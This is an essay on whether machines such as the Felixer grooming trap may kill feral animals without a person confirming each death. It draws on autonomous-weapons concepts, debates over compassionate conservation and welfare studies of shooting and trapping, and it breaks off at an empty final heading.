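# Whether a machine may decide to kill an animal without human confirmation

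## What it means for a machine to decide to kill

Park rangers in the rainforests of northern Queensland kill feral cats with a machine called the Felixer. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) describes a ranger dragging a shovel over damp earth until the ground was level enough for the machine's lasers. The ranger sets up the machine and leaves. When a cat walks past, sensors detect it, software classifies it as a cat, and the machine squirts the animal's fur with a gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate). The cat licks itself clean and dies a short time later. The machine takes a photograph and resets itself, according to *Felixer grooming traps* (PestSmart, 2020), an Australian guidance page for land managers. A ranger may look at the photograph on the next visit, but nobody watches the cat pass or approves the killing of that particular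 animal.

The Felixer is one device that identifies an animal and kills it without a person approving the individual death. Snap traps, poison baits and slaughter lines have long killed without a human decision for each animal, but the newer devices sort one kind of animal from another before they act. Wildlife agencies, ethics committees and regulators therefore have to decide whether a person must confirm each death and, if not, what other control is enough. Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have argued since the early 2010s about machines that kill people.

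### Three decisions behind one death

By the time a Felixer kills a cat, people have already made two decisions. The policy decision is that people may kill animals of this kind. In Australia, governments make that decision for feral cats, and the federal government declared a "war" on them in 2023. The deployment decision is to put the device in a particular place for a particular period. The third decision is whether to kill a particular animal now. A hunter with a rifle makes that decision herself, while a ranger using a Felixer leaves it to the machine.

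Policy determines which animals are target animals. Any other animal that encounters the device, including a pet or a protected species, is a non-target animal. Deployment requires judgement. Rangers generally run a Felixer for several months in camera-only mode, in which it records what it would have fired at, and they arm it only once it has stopped mistaking other animals for cats.

Military planners divide up the choice of a target in a similar way. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) follows a target through NATO's procedure. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets planners may consider, staff research, vet and rank the candidates, and the unit that fires must first identify the object as the approved target. On Sari's account, selection is a gradual narrowing. Even a fully autonomous weapon performs only the last part, finding an instance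 of a category that people have chosen.

Sari and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, disagree about how much of the judgement about a target people can make before they know which one it will be. The ICRC says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that commanders must assess every possible strike before they switch the weapon on. Sari answers that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object, so nobody can fully meet it before the machine has found one. The laws of war do not cover feral cats, but a committee that approves a Felixer has the same difficulty. It can decide in advance that feral cats in this valley may be killed, but it cannot determine in advance whether the cat that turns up is a stray pet.

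### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the image of a loop to describe a person's part in an individual kill. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch set out the usual definitions in 2012. A robot has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command", wording that *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still cites. With a human on the loop, the robot selects targets and fires while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot selects targets and fires without any human input.

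When a device kills animals, a ranger who receives a photograph from the forest and presses a button to release the gel would be in the loop. This is per-kill confirmation. A ranger who watches live video and can stop the device would be on the loop, and one who sets up the device and leaves would be out of the loop. In that last case there is at most programme approval, where a person or body has approved the device, place, species and period, but not the individual deaths.

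The boundary between on the loop and out of the loop is a matter of degree. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classes a sentry gun as out of the loop even though a commander can switch it off, because no human can monitor and react at anything like the gun's speed. Human Rights Watch likewise treats any weapon as out of the loop if its supervision is too limited to matter. The same test applies to animals, since an off switch in an office cannot protect a wallaby that crosses the sensors in a moment.

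Reardon-Smith writes that the Felixer has not taken the human "out of the loop", which is true of the work of deploying it. Rangers train the software for each new setting, and one of them fitted a larger solar panel for the dim light under the trees and laid artificial grass to keep mud off the sensors. But the ranger is elsewhere when the Felixer kills an animal. If an agency is asked who approves each death, describing how carefully its staff prepare the site does not answer the question.

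### The Red Cross definition and the target profile

The ICRC (2021) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and its definition does not mention artificial intelligence. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the force on the basis of a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose or even know the specific target or the precise time and place. The ICRC's test is whether a person chooses the specific target. Its 2026 paper lists weight, heat, shape and movement among the things a sensor may measure, says the weapon may be "technically rudimentary", and counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

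A target profile is the set of conditions under which a system applies force. Richard Moyes developed the idea in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. He separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". A rifle is a "where and when" weapon, because the shooter picks a place and moment where she believes the target is. A landmine is a "what" weapon, and the one in Moyes's example explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms. Its designers intended it for people, but many animals weigh that much too. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things are that heavy.

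Moyes draws the profile and the intended targets as two overlapping circles. Where the profile extends beyond the intended targets, the device strikes something unintended, which for a device that kills animals is a false firing. Where the profile fails to cover them, a target animal goes unharmed. Designers who narrow the profile to prevent false firings tend to miss more targets. A crude profile may still be tolerable if people control the place of use strictly enough. For example, a trap that kills any small mammal does little collateral harm on an island where rats are the only small mammals. So a committee cannot judge a profile without considering the deployment.

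The ICRC was writing about armed conflict, but an ordinary snap trap has every element of this definition. A person sets the trap and leaves, without knowing which animal will come or when. The plate senses pressure, the target profile is anything that presses hard enough, and the bar delivers the force.

Some governments prefer a narrower definition. Moyes quotes a German proposal that would cover only systems that act without pre-defined goals, which he takes to mean weapons that set their own target profiles. The snap trap falls outside that definition, and so does the Felixer, because people decided beforehand that it would fire at cats. Neither definition separates the trap from the Felixer. Anyone who objects to the Felixer solely because no person approves each death has the same reason to object to the trap.

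### A scale of autonomy, and what "decide" means on it

Devices differ in how a measurement leads to a death, and in how much people leave undecided when they walk away. The snap trap's pressure trigger is the simplest case. When the load on the plate passes a threshold, the catch slips and the bar comes down. Saying that the trap "decides" is a figure of speech for this mechanical event.

A sensor for size, shape or heat allows a more specific profile. Early Felixers used laser rangefinders and a set of rules to pick out what Reardon-Smith calls a "cat-like shape" moving in a "cat-like way". Here "decide" means that the machine compares several measurements with a rule its makers wrote. People can inspect such a rule and work out which other animals might satisfy it, though they may miss some. The makers designed the Felixer for the desert, and in wetter country its rule also fitted koalas,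 bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs.

Newer Felixers add a camera with an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled pictures how to sort images into categories, without anyone writing the rule it uses. For these devices, "decide" means that the program assigns a new image to a category, and the device fires if the category is "cat". This can be far more discriminating than a test of weight or silhouette, but it is harder to understand. Moyes points out that people may be unable to tell which features of an image produced the match, and that an object that triggers a false match may not look like the target to a person.

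A system at the top of the scale also chooses where and when to act. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) imagines a machine that an army sends to search for enemy tanks. Its programmers know that it will attack only tanks, but they can hardly predict which ones, where or when. The equivalent for animals would be an armed drone that searched a reserve for feral goats and chose its own routes and when to attack. "Decide" would then mean choosing among courses of action, and people would have given up part of the decision about deployment as well as the decision to kill each animal.

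Even with a snap trap, no one controls the individual kill, so this control does not diminish gradually along the scale. As devices become more complex, the profile tends to fit the target more closely, but the remaining errors tend to be harder to foresee.

A machine makes no moral judgement when it kills. According to Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, it detects a pattern of sensor data that its programmers have labelled a target, and does not recognise a person as a person. The pattern may be nothing more than a weight of a few kilograms. The ICRC rejects the idea that machines make a "decision" at all, because a human always takes the decision to attack. That is correct if deciding means weighing reasons. The word is still useful in a weaker sense, in which a machine decides to kill an animal when its output is the last thing that settles whether the animal dies,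 and a different output would have let it live. Using the word this way implies nothing about blame.

### The two opposed cases

People who want a human to confirm each death hold that killing an animal that can feel pain requires a judgement about that particular animal and someone who can answer for it afterwards. A person can notice a collar, a litter of young or a bad angle, and hold fire for a reason that nobody thought to include in the machine's target profile. Campaigners against autonomous weapons make a similar argument about killing people. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects to systems that select targets by processing sensor data instead of taking human input. Those who want human confirmation also reject the idea that a lower error rate would settle the question. In response to the claim that autonomous weapons will outperform soldiers, the ICRC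 argues that the proper comparison is not between machines and humans, but between people who use weapons against targets they choose and people who use weapons without specifically choosing the targets or knowing exactly what will be killed.

The case for selective devices, which act only when an animal's features closely match the target profile, starts from the mistakes and suffering that existing methods cause. Leveringhaus describes the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons as humanitarian, because they would follow the rules of war more strictly and fewer people would suffer. Applied to animals, the argument is that the realistic alternative to a Felixer is often a poison bait that any passing animal may eat, or a trap that holds whatever steps into it, and seldom a careful marksman beside every cat. According to Read (2019), the Felixer does not need the cat to take a bait or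 enter a trap. PestSmart calls it more targeted than baits and less labour-intensive than trapping or shooting, but took its information from the manufacturer, Thylation, so the claim needs independent trials. If the trials support it, a rule that a person must approve every kill could lead to more deaths among non-target species, and more slow deaths among target animals, wherever the agency cannot supply that person and goes back to baits.

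The ICRC's comparison is strong where a Felixer replaces a shooter who would have looked at each cat, but weak where it replaces baits, because a manager who lays baits does not choose individual animals either. The dispute over replacing baits is largely about errors and suffering, which people can measure in the field. Replacing a shooter also raises the question of whether the human judgement had value in itself, which field measurements cannot answer.

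### The questions in order

Someone deciding whether to approve such a device needs to settle several questions. Whether there is a good reason to kill the animal should come first, since no degree of accuracy can justify a killing without one. The order of the other questions matters less.

1. Should anyone be killing these animals at all, or would a method that leaves them alive do the job?
2. How accurately, and with how much suffering, do people kill them now? How do plain traps, baits and automated slaughter perform, and how does the proposed device compare?
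3. Who answers when the device kills the wrong animal?
4. Does death by machine wrong the animal, even when it was the intended one and died quickly?
5. What does handing over the killing do to the people who used to do it?
6. Do the answers change with the species, and with the number of animals?
7. Must a person confirm each kill, or is programme approval enough? If it is enough, what conditions should the approving body attach, and what findings should make it stop the programme?

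## Whether the animals should be killed at all

Even if a Felixer never mistook another animal for a cat, and every cat it hit died instantly, the agency running it would still need a reason to kill the cats. A committee that starts by comparing a Felixer with poison baits misses that question, because it has already assumed that the agency will use one or the other.

*Why humans kill animals and why we cannot avoid it* (Allen, Bobier and colleagues, 2023) lists ten reasons for killing animals, from food to mercy, and argues that nobody can live without causing animal deaths, since growing plants for food kills animals too. It calls debate over whether to kill unhelpful and favours discussing when and how. That is a fair response to anyone who hopes to end all killing, but a committee reviewing a single programme can refuse it, so asking when to kill is nearly the same as asking whether to.

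### Compassionate conservation

The fullest case for refusing to kill the animals comes from compassionate conservation, the view that conservation should respect individual wild animals and not treat killing them as a routine tool. *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation* (Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues, 2018) gives four tenets, which it credits to earlier work by Bekoff and by Ramp and Bekoff. "First, do no harm" means that doing nothing may be better than an intervention that could make things worse. "Individuals matter" means that an animal has value beyond its membership of a species. "Inclusivity" extends that value to every wild animal, common or rare, native or introduced. "Peaceful coexistence" means that people should change their own practices before they attack the animals they are in conflict with.

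Wallach and her co-authors base their argument on character. They treat compassion as a virtue and think conservationists suppress it in three ways: by valuing animals for their uses (instrumentalism), by putting the species before its members (collectivism), and by holding that species belong only where they evolved or arrived without modern human help (nativism). They cite Australia's campaign against feral cats as an example of collectivism and nativism. They also count "grooming traps" like the Felixer among the technologies that let conservationists harm animals "with alarming efficiency".

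Wallach, Batavia and colleagues (2020) go further in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, arguing that every sentient animal is a person in the moral sense, to whom others owe respect and whom they may not treat merely as a means. They also argue against the usual defence of culling. Even if killing is sometimes necessary to protect biodiversity, it does not follow that killing is right, because a fact about what works does not by itself establish what people ought to do. The defence must also assume that protecting biodiversity means protecting native species, and that people may do to non-human animals whatever this goal requires. They reject both assumptions. They add that nobody would call the culling of human beings compassionate, whatever the reason, method or result.

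The 2018 essay argues against treating introduced animals as disposable partly on factual grounds. It says that introduced populations that contribute to extinctions are exceptions, and that others enrich ecosystems or give a refuge to species that are declining in their native range. Hayward, Callen and colleagues answer in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* (2019) that invasive species have caused vast numbers of extinctions around the world. Both claims could be true if a few introduced species do most of the damage. The disagreement hardly matters for cats, since Wallach and her co-authors accept that cats and foxes have contributed to the extinction of several Australian mammals. That concession does not undermine their moral point that an animal does not suffer less because people brought its ancestors to the country.

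### The alternatives to killing

The best example in the 2018 essay is Middle Island in the Australian state of Victoria, where foxes reduced a colony of little penguins from 600 birds to 10 in five years. Managers tried poison, den fumigation, traps and guns, but new foxes crossed to the island at low tide. In 2006 they began a trial of Maremma sheepdogs as guards. Fox predation stopped, and by 2017 the colony had more than 100 birds. In South Africa, farmers who switched to guard dogs and other non-lethal methods saw predation and operating costs per sheep fall by 70 per cent over two years.

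Dogs can guard penguins in a colony and sheep in a flock because the animals stay together. Small mammals scattered through a forest are harder to guard, although Zoos Victoria has put more than half a million dollars into trying guardian dogs for a bandicoot reintroduction. To control cats, compassionate conservationists put more hope in the dingo, Australia's largest land predator. Where dingoes live, cats and foxes tend to be scarce and small native mammals survive better. The 1080 baits that managers lay for foxes and cats also kill dingoes, so on this account baiting removes a predator that keeps cat numbers down. A device that reliably spared dingoes would avoid this objection, though it would still kill cats.

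Non-lethal methods can also harm animals. *The Animal Welfare Consequences and Moral Implications* (de Ridder and Knight, 2024), a review of fox control, cites a study in which 10 per cent of 225 guardian dogs had killed predators over about twelve years. Fences can injure animals that try to cross them. Hayward and colleagues raise a similar objection to using dingoes to suppress smaller predators, because this works partly by keeping the smaller animals afraid. An agency that buys dogs instead of a Felixer therefore still has to account for some animal suffering, although probably much less killing.

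### The replies

Hayward and colleagues argue against each tenet. "First, do no harm" comes from medicine, where a doctor has one patient, but in an ecosystem sparing one animal affects many others. They say that doing no harm to cats and foxes leaves vast numbers of native animals to suffer and die every day. Against "individuals matter", they argue that a species is a line of descent as well as a collection of animals, so its extinction is a loss beyond the deaths of its members. They also think professional killing is almost always more humane than what predators do to their prey. As examples of culls that worked, they cite fox control in Australia, which greatly improved the survival of native marsupials, and the removal of grey squirrels in parts of Europe, which allowed red squirrels to spread again.

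Hampton, Warburton and Sandøe (2019) reply as consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. They hold, in a passage that Wallach and colleagues (2020) quote, that killing is permissible if it gives a better balance of good and bad effects than the alternatives. Wallach and colleagues doubt that anyone can show this for suffering, because it would require comparing the kinds and amounts of suffering among many species in similar places, with and without the introduced animal. They also point out that even if a population adds to suffering, removing it might not reduce suffering, because culling has other effects, such as breaking up social groups.

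A later review, *Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing* (2025), shows how each of eight ethical frameworks used to condemn killing animals can also permit it. It quotes Griffin and others (2020), who warn that compassionate conservation could harm native wildlife more than any conservation measure so far, and could cause more harm to individual animals than it prevents. Some of the review's authors work for government pest-control bodies, a possible conflict of interest that does not refute their arguments.

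The eight arguments are not equally useful to a committee. One is that killing needs a good reason, and is permissible because good reasons sometimes exist. Few people would deny this, but it leaves open whether any particular application has a good reason. Another is that self-interested people agreeing on rules for society would give animals no strong protection. If that is right, it permits almost any killing, so it cannot distinguish a justified cull from a pointless one. The arguments about consequences and ecosystem health are more useful because they depend on facts about the place. The review shows that the ethical theories that permit killing animals are not limited to a few eccentric ones. It does not show, or claim to show, that any given programme is right.

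### A cat in the last colony

A hypothetical case shows what the two sides disagree about. A reserve holds the last colony of a small marsupial. A cat has learned to hunt there and kills several of the marsupials a week, faster than they can breed. The reserve has no fence, there are no dingoes, and dogs cannot guard animals that live scattered through thick scrub. If the manager leaves the cat alone, the colony will die out.

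A simple count of deaths supports her killing the cat, but not decisively, because marsupials that escape the cat will die of something else, perhaps just as painfully. Killing the cat reliably lets those marsupials live longer and protects the colony's future. So the case for killing it depends on valuing these things, and not only on reducing pain.

Both sides of the argument from rights cite Tom Regan, who argued that animals have a right not to be killed. He also held that when every possible victim would suffer equal harm, people should override the rights of the few to save the many. In his example, 51 miners are trapped, and killing one would save the other 50. The 2025 review uses this principle to defend killing rats on islands to save larger numbers of seabirds. Yet de Ridder and Knight, applying Regan's views to foxes, conclude that people should leave wild predators alone. Which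 conclusion applies depends on whether the manager is like a rescuer at the mine, who has to choose between victims, or like a bystander to ordinary predation. Because people brought cats to Australia, it is harder for a manager there to claim that she has no responsibility for what the cats kill.

Compassionate conservationists do not have a firm answer. In 2018, Wallach and colleagues called the conflict between individuals and species "deeply challenging", and said only that a compassionate person will have to endure the pain of an impossible choice. That describes how a manager should feel without helping her decide what to do. Their 2020 essay accepts that recognising animals as persons does not mean never harming one, but calls conservation goals founded on mass killing "inconceivable". *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* objects that if compassion can favour a harmful act in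 a tragic situation, and conservationists regularly face such situations, then compassionate conservationists may regularly have to support harmful policies.

The case defeats an absolute ban on killing cats, but it justifies killing only where the manager knows which cat is doing the damage and has no other way to stop it. A Felixer that runs for two years fires at any cat that passes, including cats that never go near the colony. To extend the argument from one cat to a programme, an agency needs evidence that cats at that site are generally causing the decline and that removing them would reverse it. Such evidence has often been missing. Reddiex and Forsyth found in a 2007 study, which Wallach and colleagues cite, that in 68 per cent of Australian conservation culls of medium-to-large mammals, no one monitored the animals being killed or the species the cull was meant to help. Fewer than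 3 per cent of the culls followed a basic experimental design.

### Seven principles as a test for a device

People who disagree about the moral status of a cat can still agree on what an agency should prove before it kills one. *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control* (Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues, 2017) sets out seven principles for managing conflict between people and wildlife, which 20 experts from five continents agreed on in 2015. Governments have since recognised these principles in wildlife policy, according to *From Canada to Scotland* (Moneagle, 2023). Both Wallach's group and Hayward's cite the 2017 paper, which makes it the closest thing to common ground in this dispute.

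The principles cover both lethal and non-lethal control. The left-hand column below follows the headings in *7 Principles for Ethical Wildlife Control*, a summary from the BC SPCA, a Canadian animal welfare society. The questions apply the principles to an imaginary agency that wants to run ten Felixers in a reserve to protect a threatened marsupial.

| Principle | Question for the agency |
|---|---|
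| Begin by modifying human practices | Do people help the cats by leaving food waste, letting pets roam or clearing the cover where the prey hide, and what has the agency done about it? |
| Justify with evidence | What shows that cats are reducing the marsupial's numbers at this site? |
| Ensure objectives are clear and achievable | How many marsupials, by what date, would count as success, and who will count them? |
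| Prioritise animal welfare | Could another method cause less harm, or harm fewer animals? |
| Maintain social acceptability | Have neighbours, cat owners and Indigenous landholders had a real say? |
| Conduct systematic planning | Once cats are scarce, what will stop others from moving in, and who will pay for it? |
| Make decisions based on specifics, not labels | Would the application still persuade if it never used the words "feral" or "pest"? |

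A typical application might offer photographs of cats in the reserve, studies of cat predation elsewhere and a low error rate for the device, but these would not be enough. Photographs can show that cats are present without showing that they are causing the decline, and the error rate is relevant to only part of the fourth question. A Felixer's months in camera-only mode could help, because the agency can use them to estimate the number of cats and count marsupials before it arms anything.

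The third principle needs particular care with a machine that photographs every animal it fires at, because kills are then easy to count and an agency may be tempted to report them as results. Wallach and colleagues criticised an earlier Australian target of killing 2 million cats by 2020 for this reason. Such a target makes killing the measure of success and rules out non-lethal methods from the start, even where they would help the prey more.

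Dubois and colleagues direct their warning against labels at the decision to control a species, which they ask people to base on "the specifics of the situation". A programme can meet that standard even if its machines select animals by the category "cat". None of the seven principles requires a person to approve each death, so a device could satisfy all of them without human confirmation. The principles also don't specify how to weigh cats' lives against marsupials'. A committee that regards cats as persons will demand much stronger evidence under the second principle than one that does not.

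### Whether automation keeps the killing going

Everything so far would apply equally to a programme of shooting. Automation adds a worry about what happens after approval. A shooter draws wages for every night of work and sees the cats die, so both the budget and the people involved give the agency regular occasions to ask whether it should carry on. A machine that resets itself provides fewer. If another year of killing costs little and nobody has to watch, renewal may become automatic, and the agency has less reason to spend money on dogs, fences or dingoes. (What delegation does to the people themselves is a separate matter.)

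Wallach and colleagues (2020) make this argument about lethal control of every kind, writing that treating lethal programmes as normal "crowds out motivation to invest in research on compassionate alternatives". They cite the consensus principles for this but give no data. In *Will Curiosity® Kill the Cat?*, the historian of science and technology Bunyak (2019) makes a related argument that faith in technical progress has made ever more intervention look natural in cat control in Australia and New Zealand. His evidence is the way scientists have written about cats, which can show an attitude but not its effect on budgets. The argument also assumes that killing by machine is cheap, which is uncertain for now, given how much work rangers put into preparing a Felixer for wet forest.

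Defenders of selective devices can reply that killing continues indefinitely when control is weak. Thresher (2026), in *Killing Nature to Save It*, observes that hunting, poison and disease can kill generation after generation of an invasive species "with no clear end in sight". She argues for research on gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, and warns that their risks include the accidental global extinction of the target species, but her concern about endless killing applies to any method. If a device removes animals faster than they can breed, the killing may end sooner and fewer animals may die in total.

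This reply depends on how quickly the cats are killed, as an invented example shows. Suppose a population of 100 cats would grow by 30 per cent a year if nobody killed any. Shooters who kill 30 a year remove only the increase, so after ten years they have killed 300 cats and 100 remain. If devices instead kill 70 per cent of the cats each year, the first year leaves 30, which grow to 39 before the next round. The last cat dies in the fifth or sixth year, after about 115 deaths in total.

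That result assumes that no cats arrive from outside. If 20 arrive each year, the devices never eradicate the cats, and the killing levels off at about 23 a year for as long as the agency keeps the machines running. That is still fewer than the 50 a year that shooters would have to kill just to hold the population at 100, but the critics would be right that the killing has no end. The foxes that kept crossing to Middle Island are a real example. The reply is therefore strongest on a remote island or inside a good fence, and much weaker in open country, where an agency that buys Felixers may be committing itself to killing cats indefinitely. It also depends on the devices reaching enough of the cats, which only field trials can establish.

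Even if the machines succeeded quickly at one site, the worry would remain, because an agency that is pleased with them may buy more and use them where it would otherwise have tried something else. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare similar reserves with and without automated devices, recording the total number of cats killed, the numbers of prey and the date when killing stopped. They would also need to track the agency's spending on non-lethal methods before and after it bought the devices.

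Neither side bases its argument on a comparison of this kind. Wallach and colleagues assert the crowding-out effect, and Thresher's case concerns a different technology. Older culls are unlikely to provide the comparison if most of them did not even monitor the species they were meant to protect. A committee should therefore not refuse a device merely on the claim that automation entrenches killing, or approve one merely on the claim that it will eradicate the animals. It can ask the agency, which should know, whether the site is closed to new arrivals. A Felixer's photographs would supply most of the figures on kills at little extra cost, but somebody would have to insist on the prey counts and the budgets.

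## How accurately and humanely people kill

An agency with a good reason to kill animals still has to show that a machine would do it no worse than people do. To judge that, a committee needs to know how often people wound the animals they shoot, how long the animals take to die, and how often people shoot the wrong animal. Researchers can answer the first two questions fairly well for deer, pigs, horses and camels, mostly from studies of helicopter shooting in Australia. A committee considering a Felixer cannot assume these figures apply to cats, which are much smaller targets.

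### What shooting studies measure

When Jordan Hampton and other Australian researchers studied the shooting of feral camels in 2014, they used four measures that later studies have adopted with small changes. Cox, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Thermal aerial culling for the control of vertebrate pest populations*, define them roughly as follows:

- Wounding rate: the proportion of animals that a bullet hits but does not incapacitate.
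- Time to incapacitation: how long it takes until the animal lies still and observers regard it as unconscious.
- Instantaneous incapacitation rate: the proportion of animals that collapse unconscious at once.
- Wound location: where on the body the bullets struck, which someone has to establish by examining the carcass.

Researchers measure time to incapacitation rather than time to death partly because nobody can confirm a death from the air. Incapacitation is also closer to what matters for welfare, since *Animal Welfare in Predator Control* (Nunny, 2020) reports that many scientists think an animal can suffer only while it is conscious. However, an animal that looks unconscious may regain consciousness. Hunters who have not timed incapacitation can instead measure how far the animal ran after being shot. *Defining animal welfare standards in hunting* (Stokke, Arnemo and colleagues, 2018)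 presents a model that grades shooting quality from that distance and the animal's body mass.

The four measures leave out the chase, so Forsyth, Bengsen and colleagues (2025) timed it separately in *Rifles and shotguns have similar animal welfare outcomes during aerial culling*. Their longest chase of a fallow deer took 9 minutes 47 seconds, while no deer took longer than about two minutes to lose consciousness after the first shot. A device that waits for an animal to come to it causes no chase.

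### A score for suffering

Timing how long an animal takes to die is little help in comparing shooting with trapping, because a trapped animal may suffer for hours before anyone kills it. Sharp and Saunders developed a humaneness model for such comparisons in Australia in 2008. A panel of scientists and practitioners grades a written procedure in two parts, as Beausoleil, Baker and Sharp (2022) explain in *Scientific Assessment of the Welfare of Trapped Mammals*.

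Part A covers what happens to the animal before the killing method takes effect. The panel rates the impact on its food and water, surroundings, health, behaviour and mental state, each on a scale from none to extreme. The rating for mental state reflects the other four and usually becomes the overall rating. The panel then uses a grid to combine the overall rating with the duration of the impact, from seconds to weeks, into a grade from 1 to 8. Part B uses a similar grid to grade the killing itself from A to H, covering the time until the animal permanently loses consciousness. The best result is 1A and the worst is 8H.

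The grades are ranks, so a method graded 6 is worse than one graded 3 but not necessarily twice as bad. The model also has no rule for ranking 5B against 3D. For example, Baker, Sharp and Macdonald (2016), in *Assessing Animal Welfare Impacts in the Management of European Rabbits*, could not directly compare spring traps for moles in Britain with live trapping and release elsewhere, because the two methods scored on different scales.

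Baker and her co-authors also found that shooting crows scored better than scaring them with gas guns. Shooting could score better because the model grades suffering and gives no weight to the loss of life. A committee that counts death as a harm in its own right has to weigh it separately.

### Shooting from helicopters

Hampton, Cowled and colleagues observed the shooting of 192 camels during routine culls and examined 715 carcasses for *Quantitative analysis of animal-welfare outcomes in helicopter shooting*. Cox and her co-authors studied feral pigs on Kangaroo Island and fallow deer on the South Australian mainland in 2021. In their helicopter, an operator with a thermal camera sat behind the shooter, found animals under the trees and kept track of them after the first shot. The researchers worked from video and did not inspect the carcasses. At least one author works for Aerial Thermal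 Hunting Services, which has an obvious interest in the result.

Forsyth and his colleagues ran the most rigorous of these studies, in New South Wales in 2023. They randomly assigned a rifle or one of three kinds of shotgun ammunition to each of 17 flights. A veterinarian sat beside the shooter and timed events with a voice recorder. Where the pilot could land safely, the veterinarian checked the deer for a heartbeat and an eye reflex, typically about two and a half minutes after it had stopped moving. All 76 deer the veterinarian checked were dead.

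The NSW Government's *Animal Welfare Assessment of Feral Horse Aerial Shooting* describes how two independent veterinarians used similar methods to assess two days of horse shooting in Kosciuszko National Park in November 2023. They examined 43 horses on the ground, but only in flat, open places where a helicopter could land. In *Animal welfare outcomes of helicopter-based shooting of deer in Australia* (2021), Hampton, Bengsen and colleagues compared three operations run under different rules.

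| Study | Animals | Hit but not killed | Time to incapacitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camels (Hampton and colleagues) | 192 observed, 715 carcasses | 0.4% | Mean 4 seconds |
| Pigs (Cox and colleagues) | 122 killed | None seen | Median 11.5 seconds from first hit |
| Fallow deer (Cox and colleagues) | 188 killed | None seen | Median 11 seconds from first hit |
| Fallow deer (Forsyth and colleagues) | 390 killed | None seen | 95% within 43 seconds of first shot |
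| Horses (NSW Government) | 277 targeted, 97% killed | None seen | Median 5 seconds from first shot |
| Deer, three operations (Hampton and colleagues) | 114 to 318 observed in each | Some, in one operation | Medians of 17 to 37 seconds from first shot |

If an outcome occurs in none of *n* animals, its true rate could still be about 3/*n*, because at that rate a sample of *n* would include no cases about 5 per cent of the time. None of the 390 deer escaped wounded, so the true rate of wounding could be up to about 0.8 per cent. None of the 76 deer that the veterinarian examined was alive, so up to about 4 per cent of deer that look dead from the air could still be alive. Forsyth and his colleagues say that wounding may happen too rarely for their sample to detect it.

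A low wounding rate also doesn't rule out slow deaths. Pigs in the thermal study took a mean of 24 seconds to collapse after the first hit, twice the median, because a minority took much longer. Only about 5 per cent of Forsyth's deer lost consciousness within a second of being shot, whereas 83 per cent of the camels died at once. Where the shooters aimed probably explains part of the difference. Almost two-thirds of the camels had a skull wound, while the rules in New South Wales required Forsyth's shooter to aim at the chest.

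The three deer operations suggest that procedure also matters. Two of them, both for fallow deer, required the crew to shoot each animal several times and fly back over it to check that it was dead. The third, for chital deer in Queensland, followed a voluntary code with few such requirements. Its shooter hit the deer fewer times and less often in the head or chest, and some deer survived with wounds. The study cannot show that the looser rules caused the worse result, because the species, shooter and helicopter also differed, but Hampton and his co-authors recommend the stricter rules nationwide.

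### Deer stalkers in Britain

Aebischer, Wheatley and Rose (2014), in *Factors Associated with Shooting Accuracy and Wounding Rate*, asked British stalkers to fill in an anonymous form for every deer they shot at. The 102 volunteers reported 2,281 first shots, of which 2,179 hit and 102 missed. Of the deer hit, 2,026 died from the first shot within two minutes, 125 needed a further shot, and 28 escaped wounded.

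The two studies define the wounding rate differently. Aebischer and his co-authors count every deer that the first shot hit but did not kill, which was 7 per cent of those hit. Forsyth and his co-authors count only wounded animals that get away, which would make the stalkers' rate 1.3 per cent. An applicant could make a new device look good or bad by choosing between these definitions.

The definition of wounding matters even more for helicopter crews. In the thermal study, only 28 of the 278 animals with complete records collapsed after a single hit. Counting every animal hit more than once as wounded would raise the wounding rate from zero to 90 per cent. That would be unfair to a crew that fires again as a precaution, but the difference shows why a committee should ask how wounding was defined when it is given a rate.

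Some of the reported misses may also have been hits. A stalker assumes he has missed if he sees no reaction from the deer and finds no blood or hair, but he can overlook these signs. If every reported miss was a wound, the first shot wounded 11 per cent of the deer the stalkers fired at. This upper limit varies by species, from 3 per cent for muntjac, a very small deer, to 17 per cent for red deer.

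### Catching an animal alive and then killing it

Live trapping is an old practice in which a person confirms each kill. The trap catches an animal with nobody there and holds it until the trapper arrives and decides whether to kill it.

Beausoleil and her co-authors reproduce an Australian panel's grades for trapping wild dogs. The panel assumed that trappers checked every 24 hours and set their traps in the shade in fair weather. A cage trap, in which dogs mostly suffer minor injuries to the teeth, mouth and nose, received a 4 for the time before the killing. A padded foot-hold trap received a 5 because it causes skin cuts, some dislocated legs and hours of struggling. Heavier padded traps, which tend to close higher on the leg and can break or sever it, received a 5 or 6. In every case the dog may go up to a day without water.

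The killing method then makes a large difference. A shot to the trapped dog's head received a B, with mild suffering for a few seconds, mostly from the approach of a human. Lethal injection received a C. Strychnine, which causes hours of seizures before the dog dies of exhaustion or suffocation, received a G. Shooting a trapped dog is therefore much more humane than poisoning it, but the dog has still spent hours in the trap before the person arrives.

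Baker's work on crows shows the same trade-off. Her team graded three methods and ranked cage trapping below both shooting and scaring. Someone checks the trap once a day, and the trapper then breaks the bird's neck by hand. An agency that wants a human to confirm each death should therefore consider what happens to the animal while it waits.

The panel that graded the dog traps considered only target animals. Other animals may also step into a trap, and a full assessment would record how many were caught, their injuries and how many survived after release. A person who finds a non-target animal alive can let it go, which is impossible after a kill trap has closed on it, but an animal released with a broken leg may still die.

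### Why the results vary

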